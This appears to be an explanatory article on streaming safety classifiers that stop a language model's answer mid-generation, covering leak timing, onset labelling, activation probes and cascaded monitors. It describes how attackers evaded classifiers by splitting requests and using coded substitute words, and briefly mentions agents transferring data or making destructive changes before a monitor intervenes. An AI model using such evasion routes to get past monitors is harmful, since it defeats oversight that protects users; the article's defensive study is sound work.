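# Circuit-breaker classifiers: stopping a language model's answer while it is being written

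## What a circuit-breaker classifier does while a model answers

A circuit-breaker classifier is a program that scores a language model's answer as the model writes it, and can stop the answer if the score indicates harmful content. Engineers also call it a streaming classifier or a streaming guard. It is often a second, smaller language model running alongside the one it monitors, which is called the guarded model. Anthropic runs such classifiers on Claude 4 and all later Claude models, as it tells developers in *Handle streaming refusals*. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that Alibaba's Qwen team has released for anyone to use.

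"Circuit breaking" also refers to representation rerouting, a training method that changes the guarded model's own internal activations so that harmful answers break down. It requires no separate classifier to monitor the text.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes how likely each possible token is to come next, given the conversation so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. The text already written is called the prefix, and nothing after it exists yet. *FreoStream* (2026), which proposes one design of streaming guard, represents the question as x and the model's answer as y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. At step t, the guard classifies the newest token, yₜ, as "safe" or "unsafe" based on x and the tokens before yₜ. The answer continues if the token is safe and is blocked if it is unsafe.

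Long answers take a noticeable time to write. By default, OpenAI's programming interface generates the whole output before sending any of it, but developers can switch on streaming. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* recommends this for long answers because users can start reading while the model is still producing the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper on safeguards of this kind, treats streaming as something a safeguard has to preserve, because a defence that makes every user wait for every answer is not practical to deploy, however well it catches harm.

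### An answer that turns harmful partway through

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), the technical report on an openly released streaming guard, explains why checking only the question, though simpler, is not enough. A conversation can escalate slowly, a role-play can drift, and a web page that the model reads for the user can carry instructions the user never wrote. A model also sometimes produces harmful content without any of these causes. In one of the report's examples, a benign question about pesticide toxicity draws an answer that turns, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route.

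Someone asks how dangerous a garden pesticide is to people. The answer begins with the symptoms of exposure, moves on to gloves, safe storage and when to ring a poison centre, and then gives operational detail about making a toxic substance. The onset is the point where the harmful content begins. Lenin and colleagues define it as the first character of the earliest span that makes the answer unsafe. Everything before the onset is harmless and would have been a good answer if the model had stopped there.

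The classifier scores each successive prefix. On the pesticide answer, a good classifier keeps the score low through the paragraphs on gloves and storage and raises it soon after the onset. In the simplest arrangement, the system acts when the score passes a threshold the operator set beforehand. The verdict is latched, meaning that later harmless text cannot reverse it. Sharma and colleagues point out that a system cannot retract the decision once it has stopped the stream. A closing paragraph of safety advice would not bring the pesticide answer back, because the user would never receive that paragraph.

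A false alarm is a harmless answer that the system stops. The pesticide answer would have been one if it had covered only gloves and storage and the system had still cut it off. A miss is a harmful answer that the system lets through, which in this example would give the user the whole synthesis route. A leak is the harmful text that the user has already seen when the system stops an answer. Some leak is almost unavoidable when text goes straight to the screen. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own guard, which stops a harmful answer only after the model has emitted the tokens between the onset of harm and the stop.

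Lenin and colleagues note that in typical collections of harmful answers, nearly every example is harmful from its first token. Answers that become harmful only later are less common and more demanding, but they help show whether a classifier's output depends on the answer or only on the question.

When a classifier stops Claude partway through a reply, the developer receives the text written so far, the machine-readable stop reason "refusal", and a note of the policy category concerned. Anthropic distinguishes this from the model's own refusals, where Claude declines in ordinary text. It also tells developers to rephrase or remove the turn that caused the stop, or to clear the conversation, because otherwise further refusals will follow.

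### Three times at which to check

An operator can check an answer after the user has seen it, check all of it before the user sees any, or check it during generation. The choice is a tradeoff between delay and exposure to harmful text. Suppose, for illustration, that the pesticide answer is 600 tokens long and the model writes 50 tokens a second, so the whole answer takes 12 seconds. The onset is at token 401, and the classifier's score passes the threshold at token 420.

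| Check | Wait before the first words | Harmful tokens the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer is complete, text already shown | almost none | 200 |
| After the answer is complete, all text held back | 12 seconds, plus the check | 0 |
| During generation, text shown at once | almost none | 20 |
| During generation, newest 25 tokens held back | half a second | 0 |

Checking a finished answer suits an operator who wants to audit past conversations, but it comes too late for someone reading the answer as it is written. For a time, most openly available guard models could only check finished text, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives this as the reason for building a version that works token by token. *Kelp* (2025), which proposes another streaming guard, lists the same problem, adding that checks on finished text cause delay and may expose the user to unsafe content first. Some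 commercial tools still check only finished text. According to OpenAI, a developer who asks it for moderation scores along with a streamed answer gets them only once the full output exists.

Holding back the whole answer until it has been checked keeps users from seeing violating content, provided the check is right. This is the default in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends it where compliance is critical, and warns that with streaming switched on, violating content "may briefly appear" before the check reacts. Microsoft's filter on its Azure service works similarly for answers that are not streamed. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that a filtered answer normally comes back with no content, though in rare cases a long one returns in part. The drawback is that users have to wait for the full answer, and the wait is longest for long answers,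 where streaming helps most.

An operator can delay answers for only some users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if a user may be violating the company's policies, OpenAI can delay the stream while it runs additional checks. The text starts to appear only if the answer passes, so the user sees none of an answer that fails. Other users get their answers without this delay.

A circuit-breaker classifier checks an answer while the model is generating it. In the Qwen design, each token goes to the classifier as soon as the model produces it, and the classifier runs in parallel with generation. The user notices nothing unless the system stops the answer. With the figures above, the system stops at token 420, after 20 tokens, or about a sentence, have leaked. Whether that matters depends on the subject, since one sentence of a long procedure may be useless by itself, but a single line could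 contain the one fact someone was missing.

Most real systems fall between showing text immediately and holding back the whole answer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings that Amazon's Bedrock service offers developers. In the default, more cautious setting, the service collects the answer in chunks and scans each chunk before releasing it. In the faster setting, it releases chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks whatever follows a bad one. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a comparable fast mode, which guarantees the stop signal within a window of about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is roughly 170 English words, which can contain a good deal of operational detail.

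*SentGuard* (2026) argues for checking an answer one sentence at a time, with a small buffer that releases only sentences the guard has cleared. It argues that judging every token requires frequent calls to the guard and produces verdicts that keep changing, because part of a sentence carries only part of its meaning. The paper reports that its guard found unsafe content within fewer sentences than rival systems did on five test sets, one of which the research team built itself. Waiting for each sentence still causes a small delay. Lenin and colleagues keep token-by-token scoring and suggest a short buffer only for operators who cannot tolerate any leak on the most severe topics. In the last row of the table, which shows such a buffer, the score passes the threshold at token 420, when the user has seen the text only as far as token 395, so the harmful part never leaves the buffer.

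### The same opening words can end in different answers

A classifier that checks an answer while it is being written must decide when there is enough evidence to act, as well as whether the answer is harmful. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The sentence might go on to mention a licence and a professional laboratory, and end as a refusal. It could also lead into a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Reading the opening more carefully doesn't show which, because the model hasn't written the rest yet. OpenAI also warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate than whole ones.

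One shortcut is to take a moderation model built for finished answers and run it on the prefix at intervals. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which introduces a monitor trained for partial text, criticizes existing tools that do this for treating an incomplete answer as complete. At token 300, the pesticide answer reads as a short, harmless leaflet about gloves. Such a tool correctly classifies that text as safe but gives no warning of what follows.

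Researchers also differ on what the score on a prefix should mean. Lenin and colleagues have their guard estimate whether the answer so far is unsafe. Sharma and colleagues train theirs to predict, from the prefix, whether the full answer will turn out harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) makes the forecast explicit and scores a prefix by the harmfulness of its likely continuations. The two readings agree on most text but differ just before the harm begins. Suppose that by token 390 the pesticide answer has begun to lean towards manufacture but has not yet revealed anything harmful. A high score there is an error on the first reading and a good prediction on the second. Forecasting can therefore stop an answer earlier, even before any harm appears, but it will also cut off some answers that would have turned out harmless.

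This leads to two errors that cannot arise with a finished text, which Lenin and colleagues add to the ordinary false alarm and miss. The first is stopping on a prefix that would have stayed safe. For example, the score jumps when the pesticide answer names a toxic ingredient, and the user loses a paragraph on first aid. The second is stopping only after unsafe content has reached the user. Streaming guards also block sensitive but harmless material too readily and do worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. *FreoStream* attributes both weaknesses to the missing future text.

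Lowering the classifier's threshold stops the pesticide answer closer to token 401, so less harmful text leaks, but it also cuts off more harmless answers about poisons mid-sentence. Raising it has the opposite effect. A better classifier reduces this tradeoff but cannot eliminate it as long as harmless and harmful answers begin with the same words.

A fault outside the classifier can also make a stop late. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their system, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most questions in a domain. The cause turned out to be a deployment fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The length of a leak depends both on how soon the score passes the threshold after harmful content begins and on how quickly the rest of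 the system then stops the answer.

Ordinary accuracy figures leave out most of this. When Lenin and colleagues test their guard on standard benchmarks, they count a harmful answer as caught if the stopping rule fires at any token. Stopping the pesticide answer at token 420 therefore counts the same as stopping it at token 599, although the user has read 20 harmful tokens in the first case and 199 in the second.

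## What the classifier reads and what it costs to run

The pesticide answer in the earlier example is 600 tokens long, so a classifier that scores every prefix scores it 600 times. How much computing this takes depends on the classifier's size and how much text it processes at each step. Anthropic changed both between January 2025 and January 2026, and has published how much computing four successive designs need relative to one another.

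### Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer

The system that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 has two classifiers. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned, meaning it trained an existing model further on examples of a single task. The input classifier reads the whole prompt inside a template that describes the task. It then classifies the prompt by predicting the next token, much as a chatbot produces the first word of a reply. It has no access to the guarded model's answer.

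The output classifier reads only the answer. It is a language model with an added component. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally uses to predict the next token. Anthropic added a linear head, a small component that multiplies each number in the last list by a learned weight and adds up the results to give one score. The classifier can therefore score every token without writing any text. It also keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process them again when a new token arrives.

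Some answers are impossible to judge without the prompt. If the prompt sets up harmless words as code for dangerous substances, the answer may contain only harmless words, and the output classifier has no way to identify what they stand for. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication, or that ask for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. On a sample of prompts from their attack programme, the input classifier cut the attacks' success rate from about 14% to 2%, and the output classifier brought it down to 0.5%.

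The first version of this system required a lot of computation because its classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding. For the next version, Anthropic used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues estimated that this would add 23.7% to the computation the guarded model needs by itself. They applied estimated costs per token to a random sample of real queries and assumed an efficient implementation, so the figure is a projection rather than a measurement of a running system.

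Sharma and colleagues also tried instructing an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, with and without worked examples. Each variant cost more than the fine-tuned pair. Smaller fine-tuned classifiers would have cost less but been less accurate. When they trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

### Reading the answer together with the conversation

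Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that attackers had found ways past the input and output classifiers. Each classifier read only one side of the conversation, so it could miss harm that was evident from the whole exchange. In some attacks, attackers split a harmful request into pieces across a long, otherwise innocent prompt, so no single part looked harmful to the input classifier. In others, the guarded model answered in metaphors or substitute names, so the output classifier read only the disguised version.

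Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first assesses the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. Once the guarded model starts to answer, the classifier scores the new tokens in batches, taking into account everything that came before. For example, if the prompt uses "flavourings" to mean chemical reagents, a passage about mixing two of them looks like a chemical procedure, though it would look like a recipe by itself.

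The exchange classifier also helps with requests that are split into pieces. The guarded model has to put the pieces back together to answer, and it often does so in the answer itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that the reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block. An attack hard to detect in the prompt therefore often becomes detectable a little way into the answer.

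Prompt caching makes it practical to score every batch against the whole conversation, even when the conversation is much longer than the answer. In a typical language model, the results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when more text arrives. The classifier can store these results and compute new ones only for new tokens.

Suppose 5,000 tokens of conversation precede the pesticide answer, and the classifier takes the 600-token answer in batches of 20. If it reprocessed everything at each of the 30 checks, it would process about 159,000 tokens. With caching, it processes each token once, for a total of 5,600. A long conversation still adds some computation, because the new tokens draw on the stored results for the old ones, but far less than reprocessing would.

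Cunningham and colleagues needed no separate training method for the exchange classifier, because their standard input classifier worked well in that role. They dropped the output classifier, but note that an operator could keep it as a second layer of defence. In their tests, attackers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query against the exchange classifier as against the earlier pair of input and output classifiers.

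The exchange classifier costs about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers because it uses a larger model to read the answers token by token. In the version of the pair that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 read the prompts and a smaller model read the answers. The exchange classifier uses the Haiku-sized model for both.

### A cheap classifier first and a costly one when needed

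Nearly all conversations are harmless, and most are obviously so. A cascade therefore uses a cheap classifier to screen all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to a more accurate, more expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues next tested a cascade in which both stages are exchange classifiers. They fine-tuned the second from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first from an internal model about a third of the size and cost.

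A first-stage false alarm does not by itself block a harmless answer, because the second stage checks the answer and can let it through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a question to a manager instead of turning the customer away. The first stage can therefore be useful even if it is weak and flags too many harmless answers.

However, the first stage must rarely miss a harmful exchange, because the second stage never receives anything the first has passed as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal collections, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

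The first stage uses most of the compute because it checks every exchange, while the second checks only a tenth of them. If the second stage needs 1 unit of compute to check an exchange, the first needs about 0.33. Averaged over all traffic, the first stage uses 0.33 units per exchange and the second adds 0.1. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

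The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Part of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software around them. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 from using two stages. To save much more, they needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

### Probing the guarded model's own activations

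An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as input instead of the text. The guarded model already computes these numbers for every token to write its answer, so the probe doesn't need its own language model to process the conversation.

A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which produces its own list of activations for every token. Cunningham and colleagues join the lists from all the layers into one long list, ψₜ, for the token at position t. The probe then computes the probability that the exchange is harmful from the text up to that point:

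p(harmful | tokens 1 to t) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b. The result, called a logit, can be any number, and a higher logit means harm is more likely. The sigmoid function, σ, turns the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88%, and −4 becomes about 2%. Since a single token can produce a misleading spike, the system averages the logits over recent tokens before acting.

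The formula requires one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues count the operations for Google's openly available Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate text classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token. That is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The comparison slightly understates the difference because it leaves out the part of the text classifier's computation that grows with the length of the conversation.

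Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared it with the two text classifiers from their cascade, after setting each classifier to stop 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Although it uses so little compute, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the larger one.

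About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe when it read every layer, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. Probes trained without Anthropic's changes to the training method also let more attacks through. The probe was trained on about a quarter of the available examples, and adding more did not improve it.

The probe raised more false alarms than the text classifiers on harmless scientific requests. Classifiers with equal false-alarm rates on everyday conversations can therefore still differ on the subjects where legitimate users come closest to the forbidden material. The extra false alarms would be a serious fault in a classifier that stopped answers by itself, but in the first stage of a cascade they mostly send more chemistry questions to the second stage.

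Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to deceive, because an attacker who can manipulate what Claude writes will find it much harder to manipulate its internal activations. The test on 7,000 exchanges is weak evidence for this, since attacks in a fixed collection do not adapt to the classifier under test. The later trials, in which people attacked a complete system, are better evidence, but that system combined a probe with a text classifier, so its success does not show how well a probe would resist attacks alone.

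### Combining the probe with a text classifier

A second classifier adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two classifiers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred will get past both. The second adds nothing if it always misses the same attacks as the first.

Cunningham and colleagues had each classifier rank the attack attempts from least to most harmful, then compared the rankings. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the larger text classifier's, even though all the classifiers had learned from the same kind of data.

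The likely explanation is that the probe and the text classifiers read different things. Both text classifiers are fairly small language models that have to work out the meaning of a conversation from its words, so a disguise that is too difficult for one will often be too difficult for the other. The probe reads the activations of the guarded model, which is larger and has to decode a disguised request to answer it. But the probe can only add up weighted activations and cannot reason any further about the text. Cunningham and colleagues say only that the probe appears to use complementary signals, and their measurements do not establish which ones.

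Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger text classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. It also did better than averaging the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average that worked best on the test exchanges, so the figures are slightly optimistic. The effect is probably small for the average that includes the probe, because equal weights were close to the best choice.

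The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe twice. The probe monitors every exchange while the model is answering. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the conversation and the answer so far. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

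Suppose the pesticide answer names a toxic ingredient in a paragraph on first aid, and the probe gives a logit of 2. If the text classifier scores the passage as harmless, with a logit of −3, the final logit is −0.25, or a probability of 44%. If the text classifier gives 1 instead, the final logit is 1.55, or 82%. The text classifier can outweigh the probe, but only when its logit is fairly large in the opposite direction.

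Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records the system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 cases it received. A first stage can have this many false alarms when each one only leads to more computation.

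The table gives the computing cost of each safeguard relative to the original pair of classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues report it.

| System | What processes the traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Haiku 3.5 classifier on prompts, smaller model on answers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Haiku 3.5 classifier on prompts and answers | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier on everything, Haiku 4.5 classifier on about 10% | 27.8 |
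| Probe with text classifier | Probe on everything, Haiku 4.5 classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

These figures include the safeguard's computation but not the guarded model's. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the system of January 2025. The two percentages come from different guarded models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage when the guarded model uses more computation. Even so, they agree fairly well with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, close to the estimated 1%.

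The text classifier uses nearly all of the remaining compute, so the total rises with the share of traffic that the probe escalates. On their collection of attacks, Cunningham and colleagues could escalate so little traffic that the probe and text classifier together used a hundredth of the compute needed to run the text classifier on everything, and still let through fewer attacks. The production system is more cautious, escalating 5.5% of traffic and using about one eighteenth of the compute needed to run the same text classifier on everything.

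### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks the topic of the content. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the models in July, describes two tiers that scan the messages in every conversation. The first is a fast classifier that determines whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a safety reasoner, a language model trained to determine which part of OpenAI's list of threats an answer falls under, if any. The reasoner blocks answers that count as high-risk.

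A topic filter has an easier job than a classifier that looks for harm. It does not have to distinguish a student's question about toxins from a poisoner's, because it sends both to the second tier. It would probably escalate the pesticide answer at the first paragraph, long before the onset. But the number of escalations depends on how many people ask about the topic, however innocent their questions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get harmful content out of the model. It can ignore most ordinary biology, but it has to make a finer judgement with less compute.

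With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the activations of Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the family, but not those of Luna, the smallest. OpenAI says one purpose is to detect cyber abuse. The classifiers look for activation patterns suggesting that the model may be about to produce harmful content. When they find one, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms that the content is harmful, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise the stream resumes.

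The pause delays only answers that look suspicious, whereas a buffer delays every answer a little. The pause also means that a false alarm from the activation classifier does little harm, because the user notices a delay and then gets the rest of the answer.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers in its topic filter, alongside an updated version of its older topic classifiers, and escalates content to the safety reasoner if any of them flags it. Unlike Anthropic's weighted average, this rule does not let a low score from one classifier offset a high score from another. It sends more harmless content to the reasoner but makes missing harmful content less likely, which is a sensible trade-off for a first tier that only decides what to examine more closely.

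The system card also gives some support for checking both sides of a conversation. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, OpenAI reports that its monitor caught 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on generated text and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures are 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%, so the gain from checking both was much smaller.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers and pause for the more capable successor. OpenAI also adds a separate monitor for misaligned behaviour, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes that the user never requested. This monitor reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), its actions and the conversation. It runs whenever the model uses tools in OpenAI's external deployment, and OpenAI acknowledges that it requires significant computing power.

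The misalignment monitor runs while the agent works and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI warns that the agent may take harmful actions before the monitor intervenes. The agent may already have deleted a file, for example, just as a model streaming an answer may already have shown the user a harmful sentence before a classifier stops it.

### Open guards that read the prompt and the answer

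Openly released streaming guards mostly resemble Anthropic's exchange classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a design in which the user's prompt goes to the guarded model and the guard at the same time. One head of the guard labels the prompt, and the surrounding software uses that label to decide whether to continue the conversation. If it continues, a second head labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

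The guard that Lenin and colleagues built reads a written policy, followed by the prompt and the answer. The policy defines safe and unsafe answers in one paragraph and lists 27 categories. It specifies, for instance, that an answer that first refuses and then complies is unsafe. The guard is based on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, and its linear head turns the 1,024 activations at each token into a probability that the answer so far is unsafe.

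An earlier version of the same guard read the prompt and then generated a label as text. Lenin and colleagues abandoned this method for streaming because generating a label after every token would multiply the computation by the length of the label. With a linear head, one pass through an answer classifies every prefix. The streaming model in *Predict, Don't React* also has a linear head.

*SentGuard* can keep the written verdict because it checks an answer only once per sentence. At each check, the guard writes up to 64 tokens containing a label and the evidence for it. If the pesticide answer has 30 sentences, the guard may write as many as 1,920 tokens, more than three times the length of the answer. The operator gets a stated reason for each verdict instead of just a number.

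Some recent designs do without a separate model to read the text, at least for most of the traffic. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, describes one called SCM that typically uses lightweight probes of hidden states, another name for activations. *PGuard* (2026) attaches its classifier to the hidden states of the guarded model, which may handle images as well as text. The classifier can assess the user's query before the answer begins, and then scores the answer as the model writes it. To save computation, the operator can have it report a score only once every few tokens.

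*PGuard* also offers a cascade in which the internal classifier scores all traffic and an external reasoning model checks what the classifier flags. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a similar arrangement, in which a check on activations that adds almost no compute is followed by a slower check of the text.

A text guard still has practical advantages. It can protect a model that the operator reaches only through another company's interface, without access to its activations, and the operator can keep it when switching models. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Repeating this work at every new release offsets part of what a probe saves in daily running.

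## Training on labels for where harm begins

A classifier that scores every prefix needs a correct label for every prefix in its training data. Sharma and colleagues give each prefix the label of the whole answer, so all 600 prefixes of the pesticide answer count as harmful, including those about gloves. The alternative is to label each token by what the answer contains up to that point. Tokens 1 to 400 are then labeled safe and tokens 401 to 600 unsafe, so the classifier can learn both whether and when to raise its score.

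Most safety datasets label only whole answers, so developers have to find where the harm begins. *NExT-Guard* argues that marking tokens by hand is expensive and subjective, because a token's harmfulness often depends on distant text, and that any policy change means labelling everything again. For one of its tests, the Qwen team had people mark sentences instead of single tokens, citing low agreement between annotators about the latter. For training data, developers have mostly relied on language models to find where harm begins.

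### Labelling the harmful words

*From Judgment to Interference* introduces the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) and a dataset to train it, FineHarm, which contains about 29,000 prompts with answers. The researchers took answers from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and generated more harmful ones with an uncensored version of Llama 3.1. Three moderation services voted on whether each new answer was harmful.

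The team first tried two automatic ways of finding the harmful words. One compared each word's probability under an uncensored model and a safety-trained version of the same model, and marked the words whose probabilities differed most. The other had GPT-4o-mini make harmful answers harmless by only deleting words, and marked the deleted words. The researchers read the results and judged neither method reliable.

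They settled on a simpler rule. A language model splits each answer into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless. The team discards answers whose sentence labels contradict the label of the whole answer. Software then picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences, and only these words count as harmful. If "pour the acid into the flask" belongs to a harmful procedure, "pour", "acid" and "flask" count as harmful, but "into" does not.

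This rule locates the harm only roughly, because it doesn't distinguish the nouns that matter in a harmful sentence from those that don't. Most of the information is therefore in the sentence labels, but even these make a large difference. Only 46% of the sentences in harmful answers to harmful prompts are harmful, so giving every sentence the label of the whole answer would mislabel more than half of them.

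SCM is a Qwen2.5 language model with two added components. One scores each token. The other scores the whole answer from its last token, and the team removes it after training. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok measures errors on single tokens and L_hol errors on the whole answer, while α and β set the balance between the terms. L_logic penalizes a particular contradiction, in which the model classifies the answer as harmful but finds no harmful token in it. If h is the probability that the whole answer is harmful and m is the highest score of any token, then

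L_logic = −log(1 − h + h·m)

When h is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Through this penalty, what the model learns about finished answers also affects its scores for unfinished ones.

Accuracy here is given as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 100. SCM's F1 score, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, ranged from 95.6 to 97.9, depending on the size of the model. Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes, trained on whole answers, scored 92.8 to 98.2 on whole answers but only 78.6 to 88.8 on prefixes. Without L_logic, the middle-sized SCM's score fell from 97.9 to 92.5, and the other two lost about a point each.

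SCM stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, but the paper doesn't measure how far each stop was from the first harmful word. Stopping after 18% is a success if the answer was harmful from the start, but it would stop the pesticide answer at token 108, in the middle of the safety advice.

### Sampling continuations to find the onset

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team found where harm begins in an answer for the streaming version of its guard. The team cuts an unsafe answer after each token and has several language models continue it from that point. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the team's classifier for finished answers, then labels each completed answer. The team treats a prefix as suspect if at least 85% of its completions are unsafe or controversial. In pilot experiments, this threshold produced labels that agreed well with human ones.

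Sampling alone would often place the onset too early, because some models write harmful continuations even from a harmless prefix. Suppose the models write 20 continuations from token 390 of the pesticide answer, shortly before the onset, and 18 of them (90%) turn harmful. The prefix is then suspect, so a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges only the prefix, with instructions not to predict what comes next. It should find nothing harmful, so token 390 would still be labeled safe. The onset is the first token at which both the samples and the judge indicate harm. That token and all later ones receive the label of the whole answer, even if the answer ends with harmless advice.

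Finding onsets this way takes a lot of computation. At 20 continuations per prefix, the 600-token pesticide answer would need 12,000 continuations. *Predict, Don't React* avoids searching for an exact onset by training its guard on the forecast itself. The paper reports more on-time stops and fewer missed harmful answers than a comparable guard trained on onsets.

The Qwen team started with more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers, about 59% of them answers. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated many of these with base models, which have not yet had that training. On seven English test sets, the streaming guard's average F1 was between 79.2 and 81.8 across three model sizes, compared with 82.0 to 83.9 for the version that reads finished answers. Judging prefixes therefore lowered average F1 by about two or three points.

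The team also tested the guard's timing against human annotators, who marked the earliest unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. The team had removed answers on which the annotators disagreed, so the test leaves out many of the answers where the start of the unsafe content is hardest to locate. The guard was slower on 569 examples that included the model's written reasoning, finding the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of them.

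A test in *NExT-Guard* is less favourable. Annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers, and both the 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard and the largest SCM tended to stop the answer before that token, often near the beginning. The paper attributes this to training on token labels, which it says makes a guard react to isolated keywords. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring, since a flag on the first word of the right sentence counts as a hit in the Qwen test but as early in this one. That probably doesn't explain all the stops near the beginning. However, the test comes from the makers of a rival guard, who chose answers in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate.

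Their guard uses no token labels. It starts from a classifier for finished answers and uses a sparse autoencoder to split the classifier's activations into separate features. The researchers select the features that respond most differently to safe and unsafe answers, typically 32 of them, and the guard monitors these at every token. Its average F1 on answers was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best streaming guard trained on token labels. However, almost all of that lead comes from one of the three test sets, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. It was 3.4 points behind on another and level on the third, so these results are weak evidence for giving up token labels.

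### How a guard learned to judge the prompt

Lenin and colleagues first trained HaloGuard 2.0 on 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were unsafe. To find where the harm began in each unsafe answer, they had a language model quote the first passage that made the answer unsafe, then located the quotation in the text. If two models judging the same answer disagreed, that answer did not count in training.

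For an answer with its onset at token o, the label yₜ of the token at position t is

- yₜ = 0 (safe) if the answer is safe, or if t < o;
- yₜ = 1 (unsafe) if the answer is unsafe and t ≥ o.

The few tokens around the onset determine when the guard raises the alarm, but in a long answer they make up a small part of the loss. Lenin and colleagues therefore gave every token within 16 positions of the onset five times the normal weight. In the pesticide answer, these are tokens 385 to 417, which make up 5.5% of the answer. The extra weight raises their share of the loss to 22.5%.

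This weighting applies only to answers that begin safely, and just 3,122 of the unsafe answers in the corpus (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. The rest were harmful from the first token, because a model that complies with a harmful request usually starts complying at once. Their correct label was therefore the same at token 1 as at token 500.

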